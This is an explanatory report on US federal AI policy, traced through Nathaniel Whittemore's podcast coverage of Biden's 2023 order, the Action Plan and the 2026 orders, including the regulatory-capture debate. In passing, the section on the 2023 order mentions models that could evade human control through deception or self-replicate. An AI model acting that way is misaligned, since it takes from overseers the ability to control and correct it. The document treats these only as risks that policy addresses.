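# Nathaniel Whittemore on US federal AI policy, from Biden's executive order to Trump's Action Plan

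## Who is Nathaniel Whittemore, and how does he cover Washington?

Nathaniel Whittemore, who goes by NLW, hosts The AI Daily Brief, a daily podcast of AI news and analysis. He started it in April 2023, about seven months before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the broadest instruction on AI that a president had yet given federal agencies. The show has kept running through Donald Trump's repeal of that order in January 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan that July, and repeated attempts to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Whittemore is a podcaster and businessman, not a lawyer or an official, and he comments within days of the news.

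Whittemore came to AI from start-ups and cryptocurrency. According to *Nathaniel Whittemore (NLW)*, a speaker profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer, he studied history at Northwestern University, graduated in 2006, and co-founded the university's Center for Global Engagement. He was later the founding editor of Change.org's publication on social entrepreneurship and a principal at Learn Capital, which invests in education companies. He then hosted The Breakdown, a daily podcast on cryptocurrency and macroeconomics distributed by the news outlet CoinDesk.

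Blockworks, a crypto media company, bought The Breakdown in May 2024 and kept Whittemore on as host. Its founders had known him since 2018 and had used him as an adviser when they built their editorial division. Axios' *Crypto media company Blockworks acquires The Breakdown* (2024) lists the podcast, a YouTube channel, a newsletter and a second podcast about Bitcoin as part of the sale, but not Whittemore's AI show. It also notes that the parties did not disclose the terms. In their announcement, the Blockworks founders praised The Breakdown for covering geopolitics and "major power shifts" and always asking what they meant for crypto. Whittemore's AI policy episodes take much the same approach, asking what events mean for the AI industry.

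Whittemore's AI podcast was called The AI Breakdown for its first year or so and later became The AI Daily Brief. His listing in one podcast directory gives 4 April 2023 as the start date. CoinDesk's *Nathaniel Whittemore*, a listing for a 2024 conference, uses the old name, but by 31 July 2024 Every's *How a Top Podcaster Rides the AI Wave* was introducing him as the host of The AI Daily Brief. Apple Podcasts' *The AI Daily Brief (Formerly The AI Breakdown)* gives both names. Any episodes about Biden's order in the autumn of 2023 therefore went out under the earlier title.

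It is unclear how many people listen to the show. Every, a technology newsletter, called it "top-ranked" on the technology charts and credited Whittemore with more than 300 episodes, but gave no listener numbers.

### His business interests

Whittemore also runs Superintelligent, a company he founded in 2023. It began by teaching individuals to use AI. AI Engineer's page on the company describes short, practical tutorials, a test version in December 2023, and more than 1,500 paying subscribers by the public launch in 2024. McKinsey's *The Committed Innovator*, an interview with Whittemore, also describes the firm as selling interactive tutorials. The business has since moved towards large employers. It uses voice software to interview a client's staff, compares the organisation with industry benchmarks, and suggests where the client might use AI. Whittemore's advertisement for the service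 lists data, systems integration, skills and governance among the things it assesses.

The company and the podcast draw on each other. In the last quarter of 2025, Superintelligent analysed 5,124 uses of AI reported by 1,245 practitioners, in a study that AI Engineer describes as "audience-sourced". The participants were volunteers who were already interested in AI, and Whittemore treats the results as directional rather than representative of business in general.

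Sponsors pay for much of the rest. In The AI Daily Brief's *The Coming AI Rules Battle* (2026), an episode of 23 March 2026, Whittemore thanks four of them:

- KPMG, the consultancy, which advertises its experience of putting AI agents to work across its own firm.
- Blitzy, which sells a system for writing large companies' software automatically.
- AIUC, which promotes a safety standard against which makers of AI agents can certify their products.
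- Superintelligent, his own company.

Listeners can pay for a version of the show without advertisements, which one Apple Podcasts reviewer guessed make up about 20%-30% of it. Whittemore also co-hosts a season of a podcast about AI in large companies for KPMG, one of his sponsors, according to StationLM's *Nathaniel Whittemore*.

Whittemore earns money when businesses adopt AI, and so do the companies that advertise with him. Federal rules that slowed adoption would probably hurt that income, while rules that required companies to check and document their AI systems could bring work to a consultancy, a certifier or a firm that sells readiness assessments. A listener who hears him call for more AI training, for example, should know that his company started out selling it, though it would be a mistake to infer a motive from these interests.

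### How a policy episode runs

The March 2026 episode is a good example because a full transcript exists. Its main subject is the legislative framework that the White House had published the previous Friday, a four-page list of recommendations to Congress for a national AI law. Whittemore opens with headlines about OpenAI's plan to double its workforce, a training programme at FedEx, possible job cuts at HSBC, and the AI agents that Meta has given its employees. The four advertisements follow, and he turns to Washington more than a third of the way through the transcript.

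He then sets the scene, which on this occasion meant citing polling from Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-leaning firm, on how worried Americans are about AI and jobs, and describing a rival bill from a Republican senator. He went through the framework section by section, paraphrasing some parts, quoting others, and adding remarks of his own. He then read responses from eight people, including a Republican senator, a Democratic congressman, two former Trump officials or advisers, two reporters, and a guest on Steve Bannon's War Room who thinks the whole enterprise is anti-human. He closed with a couple of sentences of his own.

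According to his interview with Every, Whittemore gathers material from posts he has bookmarked on X, from Google News, from the news reader Feedly and from the AI search tool Perplexity. This method is good at finding what people say in public in the first two or three days, but presumably less good at finding the views of people who need a month to read a document or who don't post.

This arrangement makes it harder to tell what Whittemore himself thinks, because most of the strong language in a policy episode comes from other people. He does have opinions, but he tends to give them in passing. Every's *Transcript* (2024) includes about three minutes on why content should have a point of view.

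In one broadcast, Whittemore quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, who calls the framework "a thoughtful document that will serve as an excellent foundation" for legislation. Whittemore introduces the quote with only Ball's name and the word "writes". In the same broadcast, Whittemore himself says the framework's drafters have "absolutely no idea what this actually is going to mean in practice", but he is talking only about the section on preparing workers for AI. He says he was glad to see that section included but wanted a far larger national training effort. A careless listener could mistake him for an admirer or a critic of the whole framework.

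Whittemore's wording is a fairly reliable guide to whose view he is giving. A name followed by "writes", "said" or "quote" introduces someone else's words, while "I think", "it sounds to me like" and "what I would like to see" introduce his own. He doesn't necessarily agree with a post he reads aloud, as the example of the War Room guest shows. When he takes up a quoted point in his own next sentence, as he did with Ball's remark that the framework was an opening move in a long negotiation, we can infer that he found the point useful, but perhaps not much more.

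### What there is to go on

The record of this coverage is thin, consisting mostly of audio, along with episode titles, short descriptions, and a few software-generated transcripts. For the episode on the AI Action Plan, pods.ee's *The AI Daily Brief (Formerly The AI Breakdown)* gives a date of 24 July 2025 and a length of 25 minutes, while Anghami's *America's AI Action Plan* gives the title without a description. These listings show that Whittemore covered the plan immediately and at length, but not what he thought of it.

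Descriptions are more useful when they state Whittemore's position, but many only name the topics. One in a 2026 listing for *The AI Daily Brief* at least describes his view of a Wall Street chart: "NLW argues the market is reading it wrong."

Transcripts are the best of the written material, but they need to be read carefully. In the March 2026 transcript, the software misspelled the names of Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, as "Adam Tierer" and Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, as "Alex Boras". It spelled the name of David Shor, the pollster, two different ways. Some words are also missing, and the quotation from the War Room guest begins in the middle of a sentence. The running text has no quotation marks, so a reader has to work out where a quoted post stops. At one point Ball says that "this section" of the framework heartened him, and the next phrase explains which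 section he means. That phrase is almost certainly Whittemore's, added in the middle of Ball's sentence.

Automatic summaries are even less reliable about who said what. The one that accompanies this transcript lists among its "insights" that the White House intended its framework as the start of a negotiation, but doesn't attribute that argument to Ball, who made it. The notes to The AI Daily Brief's *The 5 Debates Shaping AI* (2026), an October episode that touches on government oversight versus self-regulation, also state several judgments as fact without naming a speaker. Such summaries can show what an episode was about, but attributing an opinion to someone requires the audio or a transcript.

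### Terms and dates

An executive order is a president's binding written instruction to federal agencies. It reaches private companies only through powers the government already has, such as a statutory power to demand information or the freedom to choose what it buys. Because Congress does not vote on executive orders, a president can issue one quickly, and the next president can undo it just as quickly.

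Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. It can replace the state rules with a national standard, or it can forbid them and put nothing in their place. Much of the dispute since 2025 is about whether the second option is acceptable. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone, so the White House has needed Congress.

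Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to benefit themselves and disadvantage their competitors. Suppose the government made every developer of a powerful model pay for the same safety tests. A company with billions of dollars in revenue could easily afford them, but a start-up might give up. If the large company had lobbied for the tests, its rivals would suspect capture, and they might be right. But a company that honestly believed the tests were necessary would lobby in the same way, so the cost to rivals doesn't show whether capture occurred.

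That worry comes up most often over open-weight models. Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A rule that requires a company to monitor its users is therefore easy to apply to a private model and very hard to apply to a published one. Critics say such rules favour the companies that sell access. Supporters answer that a model nobody can recall deserves more caution before release.

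The main federal events run as follows.

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes it on the first day of his second term.
- **23 January 2025:** Trump signs an order of his own, which calls for an AI action plan.
- **22 May 2025:** The House of Representatives passes a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws.
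- **1 July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to take the moratorium out.
- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs an order against state AI laws, which the law firm Proskauer calls the "AI Preemption Executive Order".
- **20 March 2026:** The White House releases its legislative framework, with a request for one national standard in place of state laws, as described in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Heads for Uphill Battle in Uncertain Congress* (2026).
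- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance on the tech*; the scheme is voluntary, as Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes.
- **4 June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, the subject of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
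- **14 September 2026:** Senate negotiators are working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, reports Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- **29 September 2026:** Trump has signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, reports Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.
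- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win the midterm elections and are set to hold both chambers of Congress from January, writes Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*.

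## How did he read Biden's 2023 order, and was it regulatory capture?

Whittemore made three episodes about Executive Order 14110 in five days. On 26 October 2023, in "White House AI Executive Order Coming Monday", he expected the Biden administration to set testing standards through government procurement. On 30 October, the day of the signing, he released "Biden's AI Executive Order: Everything You Need to Know", which he based on the White House's fact sheet rather than the full text, and a survey episode, "The State of AI Regulation in the USA".

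Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to impose the order's main duty on private companies. A company couldn't escape that duty by declining to sell to the government. A gentler approach would have been to have federal agencies buy only AI that had passed certain tests, which companies that didn't want the contracts could have ignored.

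The fact sheet didn't make clear which companies would have to share their safety tests. In condensing an order of about 20,000 words, the White House mentioned makers of powerful AI but left out the compute threshold, the amount of calculation in training above which a company had to report. Much of the capture argument depends on that number, though Whittemore may well have added details from elsewhere. The fact sheet also gave the impression that labels on AI-generated content were on their way. In the full text, Biden only told the Commerce Department to report within 240 days on the available methods, with guidance to follow.

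Whittemore returned to regulation in The AI Daily Brief's *Self-Regulation vs. More Regulation*, a 14-minute episode of 25 November 2023, in which he read out two opinion pieces from The Hill. One favoured self-regulation, and the other called underregulation of technology a relic of the 1990s. In October he had also devoted one episode to the Techno-Optimist Manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen's essay against slowing technology down, and another to the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on managing AI's risks.

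Whittemore is not known to have said in 2023 whether he considered the order regulatory capture, or whether he saw Sam Altman's Senate testimony that May or the AI companies' voluntary commitments that July that way. Other people made the capture argument, and whether it holds depends on what the order required.

### What companies had to do

Most of the text of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) consists of instructions to federal agencies. The part that reached AI developers directly is section 4.2. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one. The reports had to cover:

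- training that was planned or under way, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done to make it safer.

The order defines a dual-use foundation model partly by size (at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights) and partly by whether it could, for example, help non-experts make biological weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Nobody can be sure of such abilities before training a model, which is presumably why Biden also set a numerical threshold. Until the Commerce Department worked out something better, the reporting rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

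A worked example gives a sense of the scale. Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a language model by multiplying three numbers: six, the number of parameters, and the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. The six is there because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and four more when the training software works out how to correct it. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text:

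6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 operations

The threshold is about 120 times higher than this. A developer who made both the model and the training text ten times larger would reach 8.4 × 10^25, which is still too low to require a report. To exceed the threshold with the original 70 billion parameters, the developer would need about 240 trillion tokens.

The order had two other reporting triggers. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, Biden set the threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower, and the same 8.4 × 10^23 operations would have been more than eight times that limit. Owners of computing clusters also had to report their location and computing power, whatever they used them for, if the clusters had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second and met conditions on how the machines were connected. A cluster of exactly that capacity,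 running perfectly, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a few weeks is more realistic.

The requirement to share safety test results was weaker than some of the coverage suggested. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* said that companies above the threshold had to test their models and share the results before release. Section 4.2 of the order requires reports "on an ongoing basis" and doesn't tie them to a release date. It refers to tests based on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had yet to write. Until NIST wrote it, a company had to hand over the results of any red-team testing it had done on certain dangers, including biological weapons and self-replication, so a company that had done no such testing would have had little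 to report.

Section 4.1 of the order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to produce its red-teaming guidelines, along with guidance on secure development and on managing the risks of generative AI. These were meant to encourage "consensus industry standards", but the section did not require companies to follow them.

### The case that it was capture

The large AI companies had given their critics reasons for suspicion. On 16 May 2023 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that government intervention would be "critical" as AI systems grew more powerful, according to O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*. GZERO Media's *Altman to Congress* reports that he also suggested a government agency to license large AI platforms and hold them to certain standards. Licensing is about the most useful rule for an established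 company that wants to keep rivals out, since a rival without a licence cannot sell at all.

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing the security of their models before release, sharing information about managing risks and investing in cybersecurity. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three months later, Biden signed an order that covered some of the same ground.

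Over the weekend before the signing, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on X of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He argued that if their campaign of fear succeeded, a small number of companies would end up controlling AI. He had not yet seen the order, so his target was the companies' lobbying rather than its wording. Meta also had a stake, because it published the weights of its models and rules against publication would have hurt it more than the three companies he named. Meta had also signed the July commitments.

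Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep learning research division and teaches at Stanford, made a similar charge that week. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Lobbyists then used that fear, he said, to argue for laws that would damage open-source developers. In November he made the same argument at two international meetings in San Francisco. He wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), a letter to his readers, that governments should not outlaw open-source software or stifle its development.

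Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, criticized the order itself, calling it "a clear case of regulatory capture" in Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, published that week. He asked readers to imagine that the government of the 1970s had feared large databases. It would have let IBM build them, while everyone else had to keep theirs under a certain size or follow rules that no small company could afford, and IBM would have helped write those rules. Sinofsky thought the large AI companies were now in IBM's position, having got their views into the order through lobbyists and contacts in the White House.

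He was especially scornful of the 10^26 threshold. Programmers learn not to build in fixed limits, because the limits soon look silly, and he compared this one to a rule that no spreadsheet may have more than 255 rows. He suspected that the numbers came from the people who had been testifying before Congress, who knew where their own research was heading and could suggest limits that wouldn't restrict it.

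Sinofsky's other main argument was about paperwork. He counted 29 senior officials with some part in overseeing AI under the order. He wrote that new companies already struggle to meet the ordinary security and privacy standards for selling software, and that only the largest companies could deal with 29 departments or call the White House to have the rules adjusted.

### How well the charge fits the order

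The reporting threshold is the hardest part of the order to reconcile with this account. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani noted in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that every open model released by then was well below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Every model from a small company very probably was too. Platformer wrote that the threshold was above GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and expected it to cover the next generation of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If that was right, the companies accused of writing the rule would have been the first to report under it, while their smaller competitors would have had nothing to report.

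Sinofsky suggested that the incumbents had picked a number that wouldn't affect them. This is possible, but he called it "a good guess" after admitting that he had no idea where the numbers came from. His explanation also doesn't show how the number would hurt anyone else, since a threshold too high to affect the biggest developers would be too high to affect a start-up.

Sinofsky's count of officials reflects the order's demands on the government more than its demands on companies. Under Section 4, those officials had to write reports, guidelines and plans, mostly for one another. A start-up below the threshold didn't need permission from any of them to train a model. He had better reason to expect that some of those reports would recommend rules later, and large companies do find it easier to influence that sort of process.

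The order also lacked the licence that Altman had proposed. Narayanan and his co-authors, who opposed licensing, checked the order for threats to open models and found neither licensing nor liability provisions. Biden had instead asked for a public consultation on models with published weights. He had also told agencies to promote competition in AI and set up a pilot programme to give academic researchers computing resources. On balance, Narayanan's group thought the order was good news for openness. Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, told Platformer at the signing that the administration was still working out its view of open models. She said she would have called the technology "democratizing" as a venture capitalist and "proliferating" at the Defense Department. Any attempt by OpenAI and its allies to capture the White House on open models had made little progress.

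Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and one of LeCun's targets, replied that governments needed at least some rules before dangerous systems arrived, because "we want to get ahead of that". This is a fair answer to the claim that the fear was invented, though it doesn't address LeCun's worry about who would end up controlling AI.

A milder version of the charge fits better. Platformer concluded that the government was regulating the AI industry "largely on its own terms", because the order created paperwork but no real hurdles, and companies could go on building much as before. Narayanan and colleagues noticed a "glaring absence" of transparency requirements on matters such as training data and the labour behind it. Large developers would probably have disliked those more than reporting on tests they had already promised to run. So the industry seems to have had considerable influence,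 but it got light rules for itself rather than heavy ones for its competitors. Critics who feared a closed market and critics who wanted stricter oversight could both complain of capture, but they would have wanted opposite changes to the order.

### Could the threshold have come down?

Defenders of open models could still worry that the 10^26 threshold would be lowered. Section 4.2(b) told the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and then update them "as needed on a regular basis". The secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but did not need a vote in Congress, and section 4.2 set no minimum for the threshold. Some people who worried about catastrophic risks from AI already thought 10^26 was far too high.

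Even an unchanged threshold would have covered more companies over time. Suppose the price of computing halved every two years. After ten years the same budget would buy 32 times as many operations, and many more firms could afford a training run that only a giant could afford in 2023. This partly supports Sinofsky's objection to fixed limits, but the Commerce Department had the power to update the number and could have solved this problem too by raising it.

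The effect of a lower threshold would have depended on the duties attached to it. To cover the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above, the department would have had to cut the threshold by a factor of about 120, and the developer would then have owed the government a set of reports. Reporting is a nuisance, perhaps a serious one for a company of ten people, but it is much less restrictive than needing permission. Narayanan and his co-authors thought some developers might train models just under the threshold to avoid reporting, which would split the market into two tiers. They also thought the reports might become "a stepping stone" to licensing or liability, though the reports could equally help the government understand the risks.

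Labelling shows how the burden might have grown. Biden asked only for a report on labelling methods, but a later administration could have built on that report and asked for more. A firm rule that all AI content must carry a watermark would in effect forbid publishing model weights, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its watermark.

This was a reasonable worry in October 2023 and a good reason to watch the Commerce Department closely. But it is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because almost any reporting rule could become something stricter, regardless of who proposed it or why. Trump revoked the order before there was much chance to see whether this one would.

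The accusation continued after the order ended. In August 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, was still accusing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "regulatory capture", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The DMV is the American office that issues driving licences. On the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker added a second-hand story that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Amodei, who rarely posts on X, responded there.

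## What did he make of the repeal and the Action Plan?

Whittemore seems to have dealt with the repeal of Biden's order at the start of *The o3-to-AGI-Hype Pipeline*, a January 2025 episode, before moving on. The published description doesn't mention the repeal. It covers the rumours about OpenAI's o3 model, the talk of artificial general intelligence that they set off, and the cheap rival models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it mentions policy only as one of the "broader implications". Whittemore presumably thought that a new model mattered more to his listeners than the end of the main federal AI policy, and he may have been right for an audience of business users. It is unknown whether he welcomed the repeal.

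He devoted an episode to the AI Action Plan six months later. Judging by the episode's description and one listener's notes, he presented the plan as largely about electricity.

### Two orders in four days

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which according to the law firm King & Spalding revoked numerous Biden orders, including Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110. He commissioned the Action Plan in a separate order on 23 January, Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

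The first step cancelled Biden's instructions but not what agencies had already done under them, because guidance and memos stay in force until somebody withdraws them. In the second order, Trump told three advisers to review everything the agencies had done, as Arnold & Porter's *The Trump AI Executive Order* (2025) explains. Agency heads then had to suspend or drop whatever stood in the way of American "dominance". *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy*, an article in Andrew Ng's newsletter The Batch, names the advisers as Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Michael Waltz. They also had to write the Action Plan within 180 days. The White House published it on day 181, by which time Marco Rubio had replaced Waltz.

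Quite a lot of the 2023 work survived:

- The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up within NIST to test advanced models, kept going. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.
- NIST's 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI stayed available to anyone who wanted it.
- The pilot programme that gave academic researchers computing resources continued, and the White House backed it in the Action Plan.
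- The White House budget office rewrote the rules for agencies' own use of AI in April 2025, but kept the chief AI officers and the extra checks on high-impact uses.

The most important requirement lost in the repeal was that AI companies report their training runs and test results. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of that rule in September 2024 but never finalized it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* says the order of 23 January "effectively ended safety testing requirements". This is slightly inaccurate, since Biden had mostly required companies to report tests rather than run them, and Trump had removed the basis for the reports three days earlier.

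Between the two orders, Trump announced Stargate, a private investment of up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure. He also promised to use an emergency declaration to speed up permits, according to Mintz's *President Trump Starts First Week with AI Executive Orders and Investments* (2025). The programme therefore included power and data centres from the first week, months before Whittemore focused on them in his July episode.

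### Electricity in the July episode

Whittemore discussed the 28-page Action Plan together with a report that Anthropic had just published on energy. The episode description on Global Player speaks of an "energy crisis" and of a gap in infrastructure that "threatens American AI leadership". That is strong language for this show, and since it comes from the show's own description, it is probably close to how Whittemore put it. A listener's saved notes on the episode record the figures:

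- China added over 400 gigawatts of power capacity in the previous year, while the US added "several dozen".
- By 2028 the leading AI labs would need 20 to 25 gigawatts for training, and at least as much again for inference, which means running the finished models for users.
- The whole US AI sector might need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028.

The last figure is Anthropic's own, based on public data and internal research. Anthropic added that experts disagree about the exact estimates. The company also buys a great deal of electricity, so its forecast is also a request for more power.

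The comparison with China holds up. Official Chinese statistics show capacity growing by about 430 gigawatts in 2024, and American developers added just under 50 gigawatts of large-scale capacity in the same year. But capacity is what a plant can produce at full output. More than 350 gigawatts of the Chinese total was wind and solar, and a data centre runs at night too. Suppose the new wind and solar plants averaged a fifth of their full output and everything else averaged half:

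(357 × 0.2) + (73 × 0.5) ≈ 108 gigawatts

So China added about 110 gigawatts of steady supply. The American additions, mostly solar panels and batteries, must be adjusted down in a similar way, and even then the gap remains very wide.

The comparisons given for these numbers are less reliable. According to the description, 50 gigawatts is twice New York City's peak demand, but the city peaks at around 11 gigawatts, so the true multiple is between four and five. According to the listener's notes, 50 gigawatts equals the power consumption of Sweden, among other places, but 50 gigawatts running all year would come to 438 terawatt-hours, about three times what Sweden uses. The comparison works only if it refers to the capacity of Sweden's power stations. Both slips make the demand look smaller than it is, so they don't weaken Whittemore's argument.

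By March 2026 the political debate over electricity had shifted from how to generate enough of it to who should pay. In his episode on the White House's legislative framework, Whittemore discussed the ratepayer protection pledge, under which AI companies promise to pay for the power their data centres need, so that local households don't have to. In what is clearly his own opinion, he called this one of the "least controversial parts of all of this", and he pointed out that nearly every AI company had agreed to it.

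### Open models as a strategic asset

The listener's other theme was open-weight models. According to the notes, these models could become global standards in business and academic research, which would give the US a geostrategic advantage, and the government should support them while leaving developers free to decide what to release. The notes also list practical measures, such as better access to large-scale computing for start-ups and academics.

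The notes on open models follow the Action Plan almost phrase by phrase, so they are probably not Whittemore's own case for them. The White House wrote in the plan that it wanted "leading open models founded on American values", and it also used the word "geostrategic". Most likely, Whittemore read the passage out and the listener saved it. This shows that he thought it was worth reading out, or at least that the listener wanted to keep it.

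The passage did mark a change. The Biden administration was undecided about open models in 2023, and in 2024 it concluded only that there was not enough evidence to restrict them. The Trump administration wanted to promote them. Critics who had feared in 2023 that Washington would stifle open models could hardly have hoped for a clearer answer than the Action Plan.

### How far did Washington's priorities shift?

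The Action Plan has three pillars, which Loeb & Loeb's *What To Know About "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) lists as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The law firm describes the contents as mainly high-level recommendations. Agencies could carry out many of these under their existing powers, but others needed money or new laws. Six months later, a House subcommittee was still working out which recommendations to legislate on, and Kratsios was the only witness at its hearing, according to the charter for the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026).

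Under innovation, the White House told agencies to find and remove rules that slow AI down. It asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Under infrastructure, it proposed faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants. Under diplomacy, it wanted American companies to sell allies complete packages of chips, models and software, so that those countries would not buy Chinese ones. Trump signed three orders the same day to begin carrying out the plan: one on data centre permits, one on exports, and one requiring politically neutral models in government contracts. This was a departure from Biden's 2023 order, which was organised largely around the harm AI might do.

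Security policy changed less. The White House kept CAISI and assigned it to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, in cooperation with the developers. It called for research into how models work and how to control them. To guard against biological weapons, it also called for stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, which Biden's order had also covered. It wanted tighter enforcement of the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which began under Biden in 2022, and suggested checking where exported chips end up. Just Security, a law and policy forum at New York University, also highlighted the high-security data centres, the tighter export controls, and the removal of what the administration saw as regulatory obstacles.

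The government would therefore keep testing models for some of the same dangers, but no company had to take part. The lack of a requirement matters less while the leading developers are willing to cooperate, as they were in 2025, but it would matter a good deal if one of them stopped.

Earlier in the year, Whittemore had compared three developers' proposals for the plan in The AI Daily Brief's *What the AI Action Plan for the USA Should Be*, which, according to its description, found "significant shifts in priorities" among the companies. OpenAI wanted less regulation and a hard line on China. Google wanted an exemption to train models on copyrighted works, and Anthropic wanted rigorous national security testing and tighter export controls. OpenAI got most of what it wanted. Anthropic got voluntary testing and promises of better enforcement of chip export controls, although that same month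 the administration was preparing to let Nvidia resume sales of one of its AI chips to China. Google got nothing on copyright in the plan's text. In the framework of March 2026, the White House took the view that such training is lawful but left the question to the courts.

Supporters saw the plan as a way to keep US regulations from holding the country back. Fortune (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance told the launch audience, "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders." Anthropic welcomed the plan's work on infrastructure and testing, but asked for stronger chip controls and for rules requiring developers to publish their safety practices.

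Critics focused on who was involved. The All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, helped put on the launch, and one of his co-hosts, the investor David Friedberg, assured the audience that AI was "not destroying jobs". More than 90 labour, consumer and environmental groups published a rival "People's AI Action Plan" that week and accused technology and oil lobbyists of writing the rules. This repeated the earlier charge of regulatory capture, except that the big companies were now accused of getting rid of rules instead of asking for them. This version is easier to support, because the plan's text can be compared with the companies' published requests. But a government that sincerely wanted rapid growth would have granted many of the same requests.

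### The order of June 2026

Until the spring of 2026 the administration showed little interest in checking models before their release. Whittemore's March episode has a small sign of this, a post he read out by the reporter Eric Geller. Geller pointed out that the White House's new framework didn't mention cybersecurity, though Trump's national cyber director had called it a core consideration for AI developers a week earlier.

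Then Anthropic developed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company limited access to it because it feared hackers would use it against critical infrastructure. Platformer reported that when Anthropic proposed to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order under which developers would release such models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The FDA can keep a drug off the market, so such a requirement would be far stricter than anything in Biden's order.

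The draft that reached Trump was much milder. Semafor reported that it would have created some oversight of powerful new models without a licensing regime. Even so, he called off the signing on 21 May, when technology executives had already gathered at the White House. In the preceding hours he had spoken to Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar in March. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," Trump told reporters. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", "doomers" being people who expect AI to end in catastrophe.

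Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. He gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that this period comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it.

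| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Which models | Those above a compute threshold | Those the NSA director selects, after classified tests |
| What the government gets | Reports from the company | Access to the model itself |
| When | On an ongoing basis | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it |
| Main worry | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Cyberattacks |

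Trump's 2026 scheme demands less in law than Biden's rule but more in substance. A company could comply with Biden's rule by sending paperwork, while the 2026 scheme lets government experts try the model. The scheme also selects models by what they can do, which avoids the kind of fixed numerical threshold that Steven Sinofsky mocked in 2023. But the test is classified, so a developer has to ask whether its model will qualify.

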